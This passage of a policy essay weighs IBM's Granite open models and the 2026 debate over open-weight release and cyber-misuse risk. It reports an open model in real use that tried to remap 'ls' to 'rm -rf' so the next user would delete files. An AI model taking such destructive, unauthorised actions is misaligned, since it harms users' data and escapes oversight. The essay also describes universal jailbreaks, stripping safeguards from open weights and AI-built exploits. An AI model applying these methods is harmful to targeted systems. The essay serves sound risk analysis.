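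A high score means a company answered the questions, which is useful to a bank even when the answers are unflattering. It doesn't mean the model is safe or the data hasn't been poisoned. No company, IBM included, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to measure its model. This matters to any buyer because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being good at the work.

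The scores also cover an older version, Granite 3.3, and IBM had reached Granite 4.2 by August 2026. In July 2026 the index's website still showed the December 2025 edition.

### Certificates, signatures and Class III

IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists several other assurances for buyers together, although they cover very different things. One is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks. An auditor has confirmed that IBM has a management system of this kind for its Granite language models, but the certification doesn't measure how often Granite gives customers wrong answers.

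IBM also signs its model files cryptographically. Anyone who downloads Granite can run a short program to check that the files came from IBM and that nobody has altered them since. This protects against doctored copies uploaded under IBM's name, a real risk because anyone can repost the files. But the signature doesn't show whether somebody poisoned the model before IBM signed it. IBM calls the feature experimental.

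Buyers can learn more about a model's behaviour from red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. IBM does this with ARES, its own open-source tool, and reported to the index that it had given two outside companies early access to do the same. In its report, IBM also published its own safety scores for an earlier Granite model on seven kinds of harm. They ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better. The lowest was for leaking personal information, a result that should be more useful than any certificate to a bank that wants Granite to read customers' complaints.

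IBM advertises Granite as a Class III model under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, "an achievement not met by many model providers". That may be true, but Class III is the lowest of the framework's three classes and covers the weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training and testing, and Class I adds the training data. Cox's argument about poisoning depends on the data being public, so only Class I would support it.

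The index leaves out non-profits, so it doesn't show how Granite compares with Ai2's models. Ai2 is plainly more open about data, though. IBM holds data back because a company that licenses text from a publisher usually can't give it away. If Cox's standard for "genuinely open" includes letting everyone inspect the data, IBM would have to give up its licensed sources or persuade their owners to agree.

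### The model that tried to delete its files

In an interview that same winter, summarised in The Neuron's *IBM asks why we even need AGI (they have a solution)*, Cox described an open model that went wrong. The model came from a company other than IBM and was in real use. It tried to change the computer's settings so that "ls", the command for listing files, would instead run "rm -rf", which deletes files and folders without asking, so the next person to list a folder's contents would have deleted them.

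The summary doesn't name the model or explain why it did this, so outsiders can't tell whether poisoning, ordinary training or a strange instruction caused it. The model's openness didn't prevent the attempt, but it might have helped someone investigate afterwards, particularly if the developer had also published the training data.

Cox advised treating AI agents as insider threats. Companies already limit what each employee can access because any of them might steal or make a disastrous mistake. For the bank, that would mean letting the model read complaints and draft replies but not send money or delete records, and logging everything it does. The bank would need those limits with a closed model too. They would also contain some of the damage from an undiscovered backdoor.

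## 2026: the misuse objection and the replies to it

The main objection to the kind of release Cox defends is that a criminal can download a model and use it to attack a bank. Limits on what the bank's own AI may do protect the bank from that AI, but they don't stop a criminal from using a similar one.

Dario Amodei, who runs the closed-model developer Anthropic, made the objection in a July 2026 company statement. He wrote that developers can hardly apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and can't withdraw the weights after release. Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the same points, and it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no models to sell. If a closed-model developer notices a customer planning an attack, it can close the account and fix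 the safeguard that failed. A developer that has published its weights never sees the conversation. People who download the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, often easily.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. The non-profit Far.ai tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. However, xAI and Google can patch their services.

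### From marginal risk to Mythos Preview

The misuse objection dates from around the time Granite was first released. In 2023 Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Defenders of open models replied that the risk to consider is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that repeats what a search engine would find adds very little risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a procedure for assessing marginal risk, in which researchers name a specific threat, establish how bad it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then ask what an open model adds. They found that the research available at the time was insufficient to answer the last question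 for most kinds of misuse.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and technology policy, reached a similar view in July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and collect evidence without restricting them, but it left open the option of restrictions if the evidence changed.

The evidence on hacking changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and write working exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. A sophisticated exploit can take a skilled person days or weeks to write. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, Anthropic reported that Mythos had discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.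 An earlier Claude model, released that February, had found just over 500 in open-source software.

A developer can restrict who uses a model only while it keeps the weights private. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's researchers reported in September 2026 that the defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

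### How long the head start lasts

A restriction like this helps only until someone else publishes a model that can do the same things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this delay for general ability by finding the first public closed model to match each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of four months since January and compares it to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the true lead is probably longer.

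The lag looks slightly longer on hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network where a complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like closed models four to seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so the test is a better measure of the gap between models than of how a real bank would fare. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

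Four to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. If that holds, between April and July 2027 people will be able to download models that hack as well as the ones closed labs are holding back in December 2026. AISI cautioned that its results didn't show whether open models would repeat the big jump that closed ones made in April.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques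 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent tests support Anthropic's claim. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

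The most concrete evidence comes from Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already published fixes for the flaws but had not yet shipped them to users. This weakens Cox's comparison with Linux, because open-source projects publish their fixes, and a cheap, capable model gives users less time to install them before somebody exploits the flaw. A closed model could do the same work, but its developer would have some chance of noticing.

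### How much danger a release adds

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level. Compared with open models already available, it perhaps added a little capability in biology but didn't substantially advance what people could do.

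This applies the marginal-risk test properly and assumes the safeguards are gone. But if the baseline is other open models, a series of releases could add a lot of danger without any one of them failing the test. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, the next model with the same hacking skills adds almost no risk by this measure, and the one after that can be slightly better at hacking and still look harmless.

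The evidence from biology is more reassuring, though it is ageing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 language models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, against about 7% of those without, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, which could also be chance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It is decent evidence that the open models of early 2026 would not have made a beginner a competent virologist, but it doesn't settle much about a trained biologist or the models of 2027.

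Developers can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Users can remove most safeguards from an open model, but they have to supply any knowledge it is missing. The filtered models could still use the information if somebody put it in the prompt, so the method wouldn't stop an attacker who already has the right documents.

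Filtering would probably work less well against hacking than against making pathogens. Hacking depends heavily on the general programming skill that customers pay for, while making a pathogen depends more on specialised facts that few customers need.

Cox told Congress that IBM uses content filters and blocklists to keep harmful material out of Granite's training data. He presented the filtering as a way to make models trustworthy for businesses, but it may also be an open developer's most durable protection against misuse.

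### Cox's replies, tried on a criminal

Cox's published replies to the misuse objection are indirect. Neither his statements to Congress nor his essay for The Batch mentions people who download a model for cyberattacks or weapons. He told the House subcommittee that perhaps the most consequential risk of AI lay "not in overuse but in underuse", meaning that industry might adopt it too slowly. Still, some of his recommendations bear on misuse.

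Cox wants regulation to target how AI is used. Breaking into a bank is already a crime whatever software the intruder uses, so a rule about uses would add little to deter someone who ignores the law. It could help a court punish the intruder if the police can identify him and he lives in a country that will extradite him. Regulators could do more by protecting potential victims, for instance by requiring banks to install security fixes faster.

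The guardrail models Cox recommends to businesses work when the same organisation controls both the guardrail and the model it checks. If a customer tries to trick a bank's complaints system into revealing another customer's details, the guardrail can block the reply. An attacker running his own copy of an open model can leave the guardrail out.

Small models are a better answer to the misuse objection. "Financial institutions don't need models that can solve physics problems," Cox told the senators, and he recommended specialised tools sized for the task. If a model can't write a working exploit, removing its safeguards won't make it write one. Cox preferred small models for their cost, speed and accuracy, but a developer that follows his advice also makes its own models safer. Other developers can still release large ones, so a bank that chooses a small Granite model is no safer from someone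 using GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as IBM's granite-4.2-30b.

Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best available models by a year or less. If that continues, a model with 30 billion parameters could match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview by some time in 2027.

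### What IBM says

IBM's most direct reply came from Rob Thomas, who runs its software business. In *Open Source, After Mythos* (2026), he called restricting access to a powerful system "an understandable instinct" but argued that such restriction stops making sense once many other systems depend on AI. He wrote that no company can anticipate every failure or hostile use, so critical technology tends to be safer when more people can inspect and improve it. He granted that the risks are real and that open source doesn't eliminate them. The essay extends Cox's comparison with Linux, though Cox didn't sign it.

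The essay does not distinguish between inspecting a system and being able to use it. Outsiders who read the Linux source code may find flaws in Linux, but those who download a model like Mythos Preview also get a tool for finding flaws in other software, and a criminal who wants that tool has no interest in improving the model. Thomas's argument about concentration is stronger. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decides who gets a head start, and a small hospital may have to wait. IBM has already joined the programme and says it has used the work to harden its own products.

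The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The Firefox result supports Papadatos's argument, at least until software makers can deliver fixes faster than attackers can exploit them.

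In July 2026 IBM signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against broad restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories and quoted the letter's argument that closed models are "not inherently safe", since they too can be breached or misused. Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, which he thought would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. But he doubted that broad access favours defenders, above all in biology, where an attacker might need little time to make a virus while a vaccine campaign takes years. OpenAI also signed the letter. About two weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Washington debated a ban but decided against it, according to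 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

IBM has also published a much gloomier article on its website, Owen-Jackson's *Open source, open risks*. It warns that developers who release AI tools openly "lose control over the development and use of the technology", and points to criminal chatbots built on an open model from 2021. The article is by a freelance marketing writer, so it isn't company policy, and it goes too far in saying that open models have no restrictions, since many refuse harmful requests until somebody alters them. But it concedes Amodei and AISI's central point about loss of control.

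### Releasing by assessed risk

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle course between publishing every model and keeping every model closed. Developers would test each model against specific threats and open it only as far as the results justify. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, vetted researchers could download it, much as they now apply for access to sensitive medical data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give users the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

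They leave the hard part, setting the thresholds, to experts and government institutes. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 outwardly followed their scheme, with testing and vetted partners first, but everyone got the weights two weeks later. The scheme also needs wide agreement, because a single developer that publishes a dangerous model undoes everyone else's restraint. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says it would have to include China to be effective.

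Granite would probably pass a test of the harm it could do after a hostile expert had fine-tuned it. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, four times as many as granite-4.2-30b, and it stayed below OpenAI's danger level even after the company tried to make it as dangerous as possible. The comparison is imperfect, since a 2026 model can do more than a 2025 model of the same size. The safety scores IBM has published for an earlier Granite wouldn't settle the question either, because they measure how the model behaves as IBM ships it.

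Cox might object to such a scheme on principle, since he asked Congress not to disadvantage open models relative to proprietary ones. Under the same test, a closed model with the skills of Mythos Preview might pass because its developer can monitor users and cut them off, while an open model with identical skills would fail. A rule that didn't account for this difference would treat both kinds of developer equally, but it would either allow GLM-5.3 or ban closed models that their developers can control.
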